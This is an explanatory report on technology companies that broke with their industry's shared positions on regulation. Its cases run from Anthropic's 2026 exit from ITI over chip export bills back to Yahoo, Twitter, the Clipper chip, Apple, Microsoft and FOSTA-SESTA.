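# When one AI company departs from the industry's joint position on regulation

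## What counts as breaking with an industry's joint position?

Competing technology companies often deal with governments as a group. They sign the same open letters and codes of practice, and they pay trade associations to lobby for them. A joint position is a stance on a rule that several companies take together in one of these ways. A break occurs when one company, the dissenter, publicly asks for a stricter rule than its peers want or refuses a rule that they accept. Companies have broken with their peers over government surveillance, encryption and online content. Many recent breaks concern AI, and in many of those the dissenter is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

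### Anthropic leaves ITI

The clearest recent case is from September 2026, when Anthropic left the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington trade association whose members include Google, OpenAI and the chip designer Nvidia. On 3 September, ITI wrote to the Senate and House Armed Services Committees asking them to remove three export-control bills from the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Anthropic supported all three. Five days later, Curi (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* that the company was quitting ITI over the group's efforts to block the bills. ITI's spokesperson gave the same reason.

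The fight was over the NDAA because Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure inside it has a much better chance of passing than one that needs its own vote.

The AI OVERWATCH Act covers sales of the chips themselves. At present the Commerce Department decides which advanced chips may go to China. FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies for the bill, wanted Congress to review such exports the way it reviews foreign military sales. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described the version on the table in December. It would bar sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell line to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It would also reach Chinese firms that rent time on such chips in data centres abroad. (Curi's September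 account has the 18 months as a review period before a licence, which ITI called "an eternity".)

The Chip Security Act is meant to curb smuggling. It would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad, so that officials could notice when a chip sold to one country turned up in another. The MATCH Act targets the machines that make chips, mainly those of the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. It would give allied governments 150 days to align their own export controls with American ones. An earlier draft banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators changed it to allow servicing with American permission.

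ITI's letter argued that the bills would hurt American dominance of world markets. Part of the reasoning had appeared in March in ITI's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, which granted that companies may have sound commercial reasons to track their own chips. But it argued that a government mandate would look like Washington tightening its hold on American AI products, and that buyers worried about security and privacy would go elsewhere. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also argues that shutting Nvidia out of China surrenders the market to Chinese products that can already do much of what Nvidia's do, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. In a letter about a similar bill a year earlier, the Semiconductor Industry Association told Congress that chipmakers rely on foreign sales to pay for research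 and new plants (SIA 2025). Together these arguments make a serious case. If they are right, the controls take money away from American chip design and give Chinese chipmakers a protected home market.

Anthropic's reasons are about national security. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January that selling advanced chips to China was "crazy" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Anthropic's *Securing America's Compute Advantage*, written about an earlier export rule, is more sober. It describes computing power as an American lead worth protecting and smuggling as a major threat to that lead, with documented cases worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Supporters of the three bills add that a statute lasts longer than an agency's rule. President Trump gave them a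 recent example by easing the ban on chip sales to China in the same weeks that Amodei was speaking.

Much of the disagreement is about how fast Chinese firms could replace American chips with their own. The controls mostly cost Nvidia money if that happens quickly, but they keep the United States ahead for years if it happens slowly. The MATCH Act is in effect the supporters' answer to Huang, because it would stop Chinese chipmakers from getting the machines they need to catch up. It doesn't address ITI's worry about buyers in third countries. Nvidia weakened that objection a little on 30 November when, Faisal reports, it announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to run software that can track the processors for US government audits. ITI could fairly reply that it objected to a government mandate, not to tracking itself.

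The three bills are now close to becoming law. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach them to the NDAA. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, described this as the first time Scott had signalled support. According to Faisal, Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, and leaders in both chambers had already agreed to include them. As of 4 December Congress had not released the final text. Both chambers must still pass the NDAA, and the president must sign it.

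### How a joint position forms

The loosest way to form a joint position is through membership. Companies pay an association, its staff write letters and testimony, and the association speaks for all of them. In a letter to policymakers the year before the split, ITI (2025) called itself a "consensus-driven" organisation and said the letter gave its members' collective opinions, not the position of any one company. Consensus here can't mean that everyone agrees, because ITI described its stance on the chip bills as its members' "broad consensus position" in the same statement in which it explained why a member had left over it.

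Open letters work differently because readers can see who signed and who didn't. They can also have many signatories. In July 2026 the Professional Services Council, an association of government contractors, joined more than 40 organisations in a letter against a different section of the same defence bill (PSC, 2026). When associations sign such letters, a company that belongs to several of them may be counted several times without having signed anything.

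An association letter only requires a company to tolerate an opinion, but voluntary codes and joint commitments require it to act, and outsiders can at least try to check whether it did. A code is a written set of practices that a company may sign, sometimes with a legal benefit attached. A commitment is a promise about the company's own behaviour, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

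Lawmakers have reasons to listen when an industry agrees. They know less than the companies do about what a rule would cost or whether engineers could comply with it, and an association offers them an answer that already covers chipmakers, cloud providers and software firms. Agreement among competitors is also evidence, though weak, that a complaint is valid. Nvidia and its customers want different things on many questions, so a cost they all complain about is less likely to be an argument that serves only one firm. But every member may have the same reason to dislike a rule that is good for the public, and members who don't care much tend to go along with those who do.

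Once one company with the same technical knowledge says that a rule is bearable or needed, a lawmaker can no longer treat the industry's objection as a plain fact about engineering. The dissenting company also gives the rule's supporters an industry witness. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, played roughly that role when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*).

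### Kinds of break

A company makes a stricter break when it accepts or asks for more constraint than its peers do, and a looser break when it refuses a constraint that they accept. Anthropic's exit from ITI was a stricter break. Meta made a looser one in 2025 when it declined to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which most of its large competitors signed. The terms describe how much constraint a company is willing to accept, not whether its position is right. ITI thinks the chip bills would weaken the United States, and if so, the stricter position is worse for security.

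Breaks also differ in form. A company can endorse a bill that its association opposes and stay in the association. It can refuse to sign a letter or a code, or sign only part of one, as Elon Musk's company xAI did when it signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU code. It can resign from the association. Or it can adopt or drop a practice while its peers carry on unchanged.

One dispute can take more than one of these forms over time, which makes breaks hard to date. Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) describes Amodei lobbying Congress for chip limits in February. ITI was arguing against the Chip Security Act in March. Anthropic did not resign from ITI until September, when the disagreement was at least five months old. By then it had also broken with OpenAI and Google over state AI safety bills, and it was the only major company that did not directly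 sign a July letter supporting open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

All of these examples except the EU code concern what the law should be. A company can also break with the others by not doing what they jointly promised, as when several labs promise to publish safety tests before each release and one releases a model without publishing them. Anthropic's support for the chip bills did not change how it trains or releases its own models, and a company can ask for strict laws while falling short of its promises, or oppose every bill and still keep them. Evidence that dissent over a law did good or harm is therefore poor evidence about what happens when a lab breaks a safety commitment.

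A company breaks with its industry's joint position only through a public act that it acknowledges as its own. Anthropic's exit qualifies because the company gave a reason for it. If Anthropic had let its membership lapse without comment, outsiders could not have distinguished the decision from a budget cut. Silence does not count as a break. Google and OpenAI stayed in ITI after the September letter, but by ITI's own description of its letters, that doesn't show that either company opposes the bills. They may agree with the letter, not care, or think the subject isn't worth a dispute. A missing signature is just as ambiguous until the company explains it.

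Private lobbying that contradicts a public stance is harder to classify. In June 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026), Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately and that would have overridden some state laws. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that safety advocates thought the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it. The draft is consistent with the June statement only if it was rigorous, which its critics deny. Nvidia faced a similar charge at a hearing on 3 December, when Senator Jim Banks, the main champion of the AI OVERWATCH Act, told Huang that Nvidia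 had spent $5 million fighting his bill and was now claiming to favour it. Neither episode is a break, since neither company publicly left its peers, but both bear on how far to trust a company's public position, including a dissenter's.

### What to record about each case

To compare breaks across thirty years and several technologies, we need the same facts about each: the joint position, the dissenter's stake in the rule, what it lost by dissenting, and what happened to the rule afterwards. In the ITI case, the joint position was that the three bills should be left out of the NDAA. All of the association's members held this position except one, which declared its disagreement.

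Anthropic's commercial stake is mixed. It sells no chips, so it loses no sales to China, and the bills would slow Chinese labs that compete with it. That fits what economists call raising rivals' costs, in which a company supports a rule because it burdens competitors more than itself. Nvidia made a similar charge in an earlier round of the dispute, when a spokesperson answered Anthropic's call for tighter controls by saying, "America cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI" (Times of Ahmedabad, 2025). But Anthropic depends on computing hardware from Nvidia and Google, so antagonizing its suppliers would be a risky way to seek an advantage. OpenAI also buys chips in huge numbers and competes with the same Chinese labs, yet it stayed in ITI. Commercial interest made the break easier for Anthropic but probably doesn't fully explain it.

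Anthropic appears to have lost little by leaving ITI. It gave up its voice in the group's deliberations, but it is not known to have lost any customers or contracts. Six weeks before the exit, Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway*, found the company alone in nearly every dispute over AI policy and still the most valuable startup in the world. The trade associations had not rejected it either. In March, when Anthropic was in a dispute with the government, the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected to officials using procurement law as a sanction (CCIA, 2026).

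The bills advanced, but that alone does not show that Anthropic's exit helped them. The exit's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had Anthropic stayed with its peers (the counterfactual), and the dates suggest it was not large. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act on 21 January and 42 to 0 for the Chip Security Act on 26 March, according to American Compass, a conservative group that supports the bills. Both votes came before the resignation, and so did the news in mid-July that all three bills were due to enter the Senate's version of the NDAA, reported in *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), which the Office of Senator Banks reposted.

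The bills were not certain to pass at that point. Semafor reported in August that the White House and the tech industry opposed them. Reports then emerged in November that Huang had had a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Huang told the Senate that he had never given her sensitive information. Lawmakers and advocates said the news made the bills more likely to pass, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026). Within days, the Speaker of the House saw a growing consensus for limits on China's access to Nvidia chips, Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported.

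If Anthropic had any effect, it more likely came from its lobbying early in the year than from its resignation. Senator Elizabeth Warren announced plans for a bipartisan chip bill straight after meeting Amodei in February. A rough comparison is with 2025, when the Semiconductor Industry Association asked Congress to leave a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, out of the defence bill. Nvidia lobbied for the same thing with White House backing, and the final bill left the measure out. In 2026 the same kind of request looks set to fail. But the spy scandal and the industry's split both happened between the two outcomes, and the scandal is much more likely to have caused the change.

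## What happened when one company stood apart on surveillance or encryption?

Anthropic left ITI only three months ago, so the results are hard to judge. Older disputes over surveillance and encryption are mostly over, and courts and agencies have released many of the documents. Most of these disputes concerned rules that required companies to help the government watch people or to keep quiet about it. A company that broke with the industry could therefore protect the public by favoring looser rules, or expose it to surveillance by favoring stricter ones.

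### Yahoo's secret court case

In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, a temporary law that let the government collect the communications of people it reasonably believed to be outside the United States without individual warrants. Two senior officials could approve such surveillance for up to a year and issue directives ordering companies to help. The Washington Post later revealed that Microsoft was the first company to join PRISM, the National Security Agency (NSA) programme that grew out of these powers.

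Other companies complied with the directives, but Yahoo refused. There was no open letter or association statement for it to break with, and secrecy rules stopped it from telling anyone about the dispute. Yahoo argued that the directives violated its customers' Fourth Amendment rights against unreasonable searches. The government took Yahoo to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears such cases in secret, and on 25 April 2008 the court ordered Yahoo to obey. Yahoo appealed and asked the court to suspend the order during the appeal.

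The government responded with the Department of Justice's *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt*, made public in 2014, which proposed fining Yahoo at least $250,000 for each day it refused to comply, with the daily fine doubling every week. The fines would have totaled $1.75 million after one week and $1.75 million × (2ⁿ − 1) after n weeks. After twelve weeks, they would have reached about $7.2 billion, which was Yahoo's entire revenue for 2008, according to a Washington Post article reprinted by the NZ Herald.

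The Justice Department said in 2014, in its defense, that it had sought penalties only after Yahoo lost in court and still refused to comply. The motion was milder than that suggests, because the fines would have started only if the judge declined to suspend the order and Yahoo then refused to comply for another 24 hours. Judge Walton declined to suspend it on 9 May 2008, in *In re Directives to Yahoo! Inc*, and Yahoo began handing over data while its appeal continued.

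Yahoo lost the appeal on 22 August. Selya (2008), chief judge of the review court, wrote the opinion, *In re Directives*. He first accepted that Yahoo could sue over its customers' rights, because the act let a company challenge "the legality" of a directive without limiting the grounds. He then turned to the Supreme Court's "special needs" cases, such as those on drug tests for school athletes, which let the government search without a warrant if its purpose goes beyond ordinary policing and a warrant would get in the way. Selya held that foreign intelligence fitted this pattern, since agents often have to act quickly and in secret. Such searches must still be reasonable, and the court found that the government's safeguards made them so.

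Yahoo's defeat was worse for anyone who shared its view than no case at all, because it turned an open legal question into a precedent for the government. ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine* reports that the government, with the court's permission, showed papers from the case to other technology companies to persuade them to hand over data. The Intercept (2014) noted that Google, AOL and Skype were among the companies that supplied data to PRISM. They might have joined anyway, but Yahoo's defeat gave them a good reason not to fight.

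Yahoo did win a holding that a company may defend its customers' rights in this court. In a 2014 statement on the case, the Department of Justice also pointed to improvements in the law, noting that the FISA Amendments Act of 2008, which replaced the temporary law, contains many of the procedures that the review court relied on. The Act requires a judge to find that an American abroad is working for a foreign power before the government may target that person. Previously, the Attorney General could make that finding alone. But Congress enacted the law on 10 July 2008, six weeks before the review court ruled, so the ruling can't have caused the change. Since the case was secret, most members of Congress presumably knew nothing about it.

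The court published its opinion in January 2009 with Yahoo's name blacked out. The name became public in 2013, after Edward Snowden, a former government contractor, leaked documents about PRISM. In September 2014, after Yahoo had waited six years for any credit from its users, the government cleared about 1,500 pages for release. These included the motion for fines, which officials had marked to stay secret until 2033.

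Qwest, a regional American telephone company, may have suffered more for a similar refusal, although the evidence is poor. CBS News' *Why Qwest Hung Up On NSA* summarised a USA Today report that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth gave the NSA the call records of tens of millions of customers after the September 2001 attacks. Qwest's chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, turned the agency down. His lawyer said that the government had no court order and didn't want to use any legal process to get one. USA Today also reported that the NSA had warned Qwest that refusing might hurt its chances of winning classified contracts. Anthropic faced similar pressure in its dispute with the Pentagon in 2026.

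Nacchio later said the threat was real. In court papers covered by ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO* (2007), he dated his refusal to a meeting on 27 February 2001, months before the attacks, and claimed Qwest then lost NSA work. He was appealing against an insider-trading conviction when the papers were covered, and lost contracts would have helped explain why he had expected higher earnings. The trial judge had not let him present this defence to the jury, so it was not tested at trial. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the programme at the time, and USA Today later said it could not establish that BellSouth or Verizon had contracted to supply the records. In 2013, after Snowden's leaks, the government acknowledged that it had been collecting telephone records in bulk since October 2001, but this did not establish what happened at Nacchio's February meeting.

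### Twitter rejects a settlement that others accepted

After Snowden's leaks, internet companies wanted to show that they gave the government less than people feared. They jointly argued that they should be free to publish how many secret demands they received. Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Yahoo, LinkedIn and Twitter signed a letter saying so, as did many smaller firms and campaign groups, according to a list posted by i2Coalition, an association of internet infrastructure companies. Google also took the matter to the surveillance court in June 2013. Microsoft followed a day later, Facebook, Yahoo and LinkedIn joined in September, and Apple filed a supporting brief in November.

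The demands were mainly national security letters and orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). With a national security letter, the FBI can ask for records such as subscriber and billing data without going to a judge. FISA orders can also cover the content of messages. In January 2014 the five companies dropped their cases in return for permission to publish numbers in broad bands. The Department of Justice (2014) set out the terms in a letter to their lawyers. The FISA figures had to be six months old, and a company had to wait two years before counting the first order against a new product, so that nobody could work out that the government had just gained access to it.

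Technology companies and privacy advocates praised the deal, according to *Gov't, Internet companies reach deal on disclosure* (Holland, 2014). Twitter had taken no part in it. In a post the following week, *Fighting for more transparency*, Twitter called the deal a step in the right direction but complained that the bands gave little information about firms that had received few or no secret demands.

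Twitter had more reason than the others to want precise figures. Over the previous two years, the ordinary government requests it was free to publish had affected about 6,400 accounts, or 0.0028% of its users. If its secret demands were also rare, reporting them in a band of 0–999 would make it look much like a company with hundreds of them, whereas a company with many thousands loses little by rounding to the nearest thousand. The table compares what the government allowed with what Twitter wanted, as appeal judges Bress and VanDyke (2023) described it in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland*.

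| Terms | What a company would report | Lowest band |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 settlement, first option | Security letters, FISA orders for content and other FISA orders, separately | 0–999 |
| 2014 settlement, second option | All secret demands together | 0–249 |
| USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, finest separate figures | The same three kinds, separately | 0–499 |
| USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, finest combined figure | All secret demands together, once a year | 0–99 |
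| Twitter's 2014 draft, separate figures | Security letters and FISA orders, separately | Exact numbers, or 1–99 |
| Twitter's 2014 draft, combined figure | All secret demands together | 1–24 |

Every official band starts at zero, so a company that had received nothing could not say so. Twitter wanted to be able to.

Twitter could not stay out of the settlement that five other companies had reached with the government. On the day of the settlement, the government told the surveillance court that the terms also bound "other similarly situated companies". Two days later, Justice Department and FBI officials told Twitter in a meeting that this included Twitter, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment* (2014). The five companies had in effect negotiated limits on what other companies could disclose. On 1 April Twitter sent the FBI a draft report with narrower bands than the settlement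 allowed. The FBI replied five months later that the figures were classified, though Twitter could say that only a tiny share of its users was affected. Twitter sued in October.

The government had a serious argument against publishing precise figures. A foreign agent who learns that a service has received no orders knows to use it, and one who learns that the number has just jumped knows to avoid it. A precise figure from a company with few orders therefore helps adversaries as well as reassuring users.

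The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, at first found the government's evidence too weak and told officials to go ahead with security clearances for two of Twitter's lawyers. Officials completed a favourable background check on one of them but still wouldn't show him the classified evidence. They then gave the judge a much more detailed secret statement, and she ruled for the government. In March 2023, the appeals court applied strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a limit on speech, and found that the government had met it. The majority said its analysis depended mainly on the classified material, which Twitter had never seen. VanDyke, one of the appeals judges, thought the public evidence was enough. EFF, a digital-rights group, called the ruling "disappointing" and "dangerous". In January 2024, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case from Twitter, by then renamed X, according to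 SCOTUSblog's *X Corp. v. Garland*.

Twitter spent more than nine years in court and lost, though it isn't known to have lost any business over the case. None of the five companies that settled is listed as an outside supporter in the appeal judgment, which names only the EFF and branches of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Congress narrowed the bands by statute in 2015, eight months after Twitter sued. Twitter's suit may have kept attention on the issue, but the five companies had also wanted more disclosure, and Congress was already reworking surveillance law because of Snowden's leaks.

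### AT&T adopts the Clipper chip

AT&T had made the opposite choice twenty years earlier by accepting a means of government access that most of the computer industry opposed. Its new product, the TSD-3600, was a small, portable box that encrypted calls on an ordinary telephone. It was easy to use and fairly cheap. AT&T expected to have made 10,000 of them by April 1993, according to a government memo published by EPIC (1993), a privacy group. Law enforcement agencies had worried for years that criminals would start encrypting their calls, and according to Gizmodo's *The Short Life and Humiliating Death of the Clipper Chip* (2023), that fear seemed to come true with AT&T's device.

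The NSA had an alternative ready, which the Clinton administration announced that April as the Clipper chip. It used key escrow, meaning that the government kept a copy of each chip's secret key. Officials split each copy between two agencies so that neither could listen in alone. At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a temporary key to scramble the conversation. Each chip then sent out a short block of data, the law enforcement access field, containing its serial number and a copy of the temporary key encrypted with the chip's secret key. An investigator with legal authority for a wiretap could read the serial number, collect the two halves of the secret key from the agencies, decrypt the temporary key and listen.

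Officials persuaded AT&T to put the chip in its phones by promising to buy a large number of them. The rest of the industry had little reason to follow. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Matt Blaze's 2011 retrospective, lists the objections that people raised almost at once. Criminals were unlikely to choose a system that the government had said it could decrypt. The store of keys would need protecting, and the chip relied on a secret NSA cipher that outsiders couldn't check. Companies would also have to pay for special hardware just as ordinary software was becoming fast enough to do the job. American firms also worried about foreign customers, who were unlikely to buy a product to which Washington held the keys.

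The government's best answer was that Clipper was voluntary. It argued that most Americans had almost no protection on their calls, and that Clipper would give them strong encryption without ending court-approved wiretaps. NIST (1994), the government's standards agency, repeated this defence in June 1994, after Blaze had found a flaw in the system.

Blaze worked at AT&T's own Bell Laboratories. The receiving chip was supposed to reject any call without a valid access field, which it tested with a checksum, a short number calculated from the rest of the data. But the checksum had only 16 bits, which allows 65,536 values, so a user could generate random fields until one passed. The other device would then accept the call, but an investigator would recover only a useless key. Blaze's test equipment needed about 40 minutes on average to find a passing field, which is too slow for a live phone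 call but practical for email. NIST replied that the design still did its basic job, which was true for users who didn't tamper with their devices, but the access field was meant for criminals who were willing to go to some trouble.

The flaw embarrassed the government, but the product was failing anyway. The TSD-3600 was the first and only telephone encryptor with a Clipper chip, according to the Crypto Museum, which thinks free encryption programs such as PGP helped end the scheme. The Clipper version cost more than $1,000 even in bulk. The government was its only major customer, and most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years, according to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*. AT&T later sold the division that made the device.

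### Apple

In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered one attacker's work iPhone, which was locked and might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write a version of its software that would switch off the erasure, remove the delays between guesses and let a computer enter the guesses. The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, a general law that lets courts issue the orders they need to do their work.

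Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, refused the same day in an open letter, arguing that such software could unlock any similar iPhone and that once it existed, other courts would order Apple to use it again. The FBI had an unusually sympathetic case. The phone's user was dead, its owner (San Bernardino County, the attacker's employer) had agreed to the search, and the government offered to let Apple keep the software on its own premises. A Pew Research Center poll found that 51% of Americans thought Apple should unlock the phone and 38% thought it should not.

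Technology companies had objected to compulsory back doors for years, so Apple was defending a joint position, which it happened to be the first to test. Its rivals Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon quickly backed it, signing a joint brief by early March. Twitter and LinkedIn signed another, and AT&T, which had once sold the Clipper phone, filed its own.

No court in the case ruled on their arguments. The day before the hearing, the government said an outside party had offered a way into the phone, and a week later it dropped the case. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2018 that parts of the FBI had communicated poorly with each other, and that one unit had known of a contractor close to a solution. Apple did not have to write the software, but the legal question stayed open. The rival companies' support probably mattered less to the outcome than the contractor did.

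In August 2021 Apple proposed checking photos on users' iPhones for known images of child sexual abuse before they were uploaded to iCloud, a step its rivals would not accept. Large online services already ran such checks, but on their own servers. Under Apple's plan, the phone would turn each photo into a short code, called a hash, and compare it with hashes of known abuse images from child-protection groups. Apple's staff could view the matching images only after an account had about 30 of them, and would review them before making a report.

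The case for Apple's plan to check photos on users' phones for known abuse images was strong. Facebook had made more than 20 million reports of suspected abuse material in 2020, while Apple had made a few hundred. Apple also argued that its method was more private than scanning everyone's photos on a server, since it would learn nothing about accounts with fewer matches than a set threshold. Critics replied that a phone able to search for one list of images could search for another, and that governments would soon supply their own lists. The head of WhatsApp said it would not adopt such a system. Within two weeks of the announcement, researchers had extracted the hashing program from Apple's software and produced different images with the same hash. Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. It later gave much the same reason as its critics, that scanning for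 one kind of content opens the way to demands for others. Child-safety campaigners saw the decision as a retreat that left victims' images in circulation, and in 2024 victims sued Apple over it.

On the day it dropped the scanning plan, Apple also announced Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts iCloud backups so that Apple cannot read them. The British government objected, and in January 2025 it secretly ordered Apple to provide access to such backups, under a 2016 law that forbids companies even to confirm that they have received an order. According to press reports, the order covered users worldwide. Apple stayed in Britain but did not build the access. In February it withdrew the setting there and appealed to the tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance. British users lost protection because Apple resisted, but building the access would have weakened protection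 for everyone.

In June, WhatsApp asked to join Apple's case, a rare example of a competitor intervening in a dispute over a secret order. The American government had more leverage, and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. By October, however, the Financial Times was reporting that Britain had issued a second order limited to British users, so outside pressure had apparently only narrowed the demand.

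### Microsoft asks for a law on facial recognition

Microsoft's case is closer to Anthropic's because Microsoft asked for regulation of a product it sold. In July 2018 its president, Brad Smith, called on governments to regulate facial recognition, and in December he proposed specific rules. One of his worries was that a company that held back would lose sales to one that didn't, which only a law could prevent. Few of Microsoft's competitors were asking for such a law at the time, though Amazon published proposals in 2019.

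Washington, Microsoft's home state, passed a law on government use of facial recognition in March 2020. Its sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, also worked for Microsoft. State and local agencies have to publish a report on any facial recognition system and hold public meetings before they use it. A trained person has to review decisions that seriously affect someone's life, such as those about housing or employment. Police generally need a warrant to use the technology for ongoing surveillance, and suppliers have to let independent testers check whether it works equally well for different groups.

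The ACLU of Washington had wanted a moratorium. It objected that the law still let agencies use facial recognition in decisions about access to basic services as long as a human reviewed the result, and it thought the exceptions for police were too wide. The law also did not cover private companies, and a separate privacy bill that might have covered them failed in the same session. Critics suspected that Microsoft preferred a law it could accept to a ban. In 2019, San Francisco had banned city agencies from using the technology, so a ban was a realistic alternative in some places.

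Microsoft could answer that most places had no rules, and that a ban would also stop useful work such as finding missing children. The state law also allowed stricter local rules, and King County, which includes Seattle, banned its agencies from using facial recognition in 2021. Microsoft's support probably made a statewide law more likely and a statewide moratorium less likely. How one judges that effect depends on whether a moratorium could have passed, which nobody can know.

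Two months after the governor signed the law, a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis, and protests spread across the country. On 8 June IBM told Congress that it had stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition. Two days later Amazon, a much bigger supplier to the police, announced a one-year halt to police use of its system, which it later extended indefinitely. The next day Microsoft said that it was not selling the technology to American police departments and would not do so until there was a national law. Neither Microsoft nor IBM, a minor player in the market, gave up much business. IBM did not leave biometrics entirely, and in 2023 it won a British government contract for a system that included face matching.

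The companies had acted within four days of each other. In the two years before that, Microsoft's call for a law had led to one state statute. Congress still didn't pass a national law, and specialist firms such as Clearview AI, which built its database from photos on the open web, kept selling to the police.

### Why rivals joined some companies and not others

Apple's rivals supported it in 2016 because they expected to face similar orders. If a court could make Apple write software to defeat its own security, it could make Google or Microsoft do so too. Helping Apple also took little effort, since they could do it by signing a brief. WhatsApp had a similar reason to join the British case, since it could receive the same kind of order for its own encrypted service.

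Twitter had less to offer potential allies. The broad bands hurt a company that received few secret demands much more than one that received many, and the five companies best placed to help had already accepted a deal that suited them reasonably well. Yahoo's peers faced the same legal threat as Yahoo, but the secrecy rules kept them from learning about the fight in time. Eventually the government showed them that Yahoo had lost. Qwest's refusal also stayed out of public view until 2006.

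The other companies stopped selling facial recognition to the police when public anger made it damaging to continue and they had little revenue to lose. The specialist firms kept selling because they depended on those sales.

AT&T in 1993 and Apple in 2021 each asked users to accept new access to their own devices, and no major competitor copied either company. Not following was the easy choice for rivals because they could offer customers a product without that access.

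Companies that had their rivals' support did better on the whole than those that stood alone, but that support explains little of the difference. A contractor ended the San Bernardino case by unlocking the iPhone, and American officials did more than WhatsApp to persuade the British government. The famous cases are also a poor sample, because a company that quietly talked officials out of a secret demand, or gave in to one, would have left almost no public record.

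## Did companies that backed laws on online content change those laws?

In the surveillance and encryption disputes, governments mostly wanted companies to help them watch people. Laws on online content deal with how far a company should answer for what its users post and for what its product does to them. American law has mostly limited that responsibility since 1996, when Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under Section 230, someone harmed by a post can usually sue the person who wrote it but not the website that carried it, and a site keeps that protection if it removes material in good faith. Section 230 has never prevented federal prosecutors from charging a site with a crime.

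### FOSTA-SESTA

Internet companies defended Section 230 together until 2017, when Congress focused on Backpage, the largest website for buying and selling sex. Some of the people advertised there were children or adults who were coerced, and courts had dismissed victims' lawsuits against the site under Section 230. In August, a group of senators led by Rob Portman and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act (SESTA), which would let victims and state prosecutors take legal action against websites that helped traffickers.

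The Internet Association, a trade association representing Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and Twitter, opposed the bill. Its president, Michael Beckerman, explained why in its *Statement On The Introduction Of The Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act*. He wanted the Justice Department to prosecute Backpage, but thought the bill was so broad that it would lead to frivolous suits against legitimate companies. He also warned that it would create new risks for companies that tried to stop trafficking. If a site's liability depends on what it knows, employing people to look for traffickers makes it easier to sue.

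Oracle, IBM, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Disney supported the bill anyway, according to C-Fam, a socially conservative advocacy group. The first three mainly sold databases, servers and consulting to other businesses and hosted little that the public had written, so they would have faced few of the new lawsuits. Oracle had also been fighting Google in court for years over the software in Android phones, and may have welcomed higher costs for its rival. But because the three companies had little to lose from the bill, they were also free to support it on its merits.

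Facebook hosted far more user content and had far more to lose. In November 2018 the New York Times reported that Facebook had broken with other technology companies over SESTA, hoping to repair its relations with Congress, where it was under attack over Russian propaganda and alleged bias against conservatives. The newspaper relied on unnamed congressional aides and industry officials, and its account does not establish that Facebook changed the association's position.

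The Internet Association switched to supporting the bill on 3 November 2017, after the sponsors rewrote a key definition. The first version covered any "knowing conduct" that assisted trafficking "by any means". Read literally, that could include a site that knowingly ran a chat service but did not know traffickers used it. The new version covered "knowingly assisting, supporting, or facilitating" trafficking, which suggests that a site had to know about the trafficking itself. According to an article posted by Consumer Watchdog, state prosecutors would also have to meet this federal standard, whereas before they could have used their own states' varying laws. In its *Statement In Support Of The Bipartisan Compromise*, the association's Beckerman said the changes would protect "good actors". The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill unanimously five days later, Mondaq (2017) reported.

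Other opponents were not satisfied. The ACLU (2017) called the amendments significant improvements but still opposed the bill, and CDT (2017), a digital-rights group, published a letter in which civil-liberties groups and other trade associations did the same. EFF complained that the Internet Association represented giants such as Facebook and Microsoft and had endorsed the new text within hours of its release. Smaller firms had reason to worry about the giants' deal because they are less able to pay lawyers and moderators. The i2Coalition's *Statement On Passage* stressed how much small and medium-sized internet businesses had relied on Section 230.

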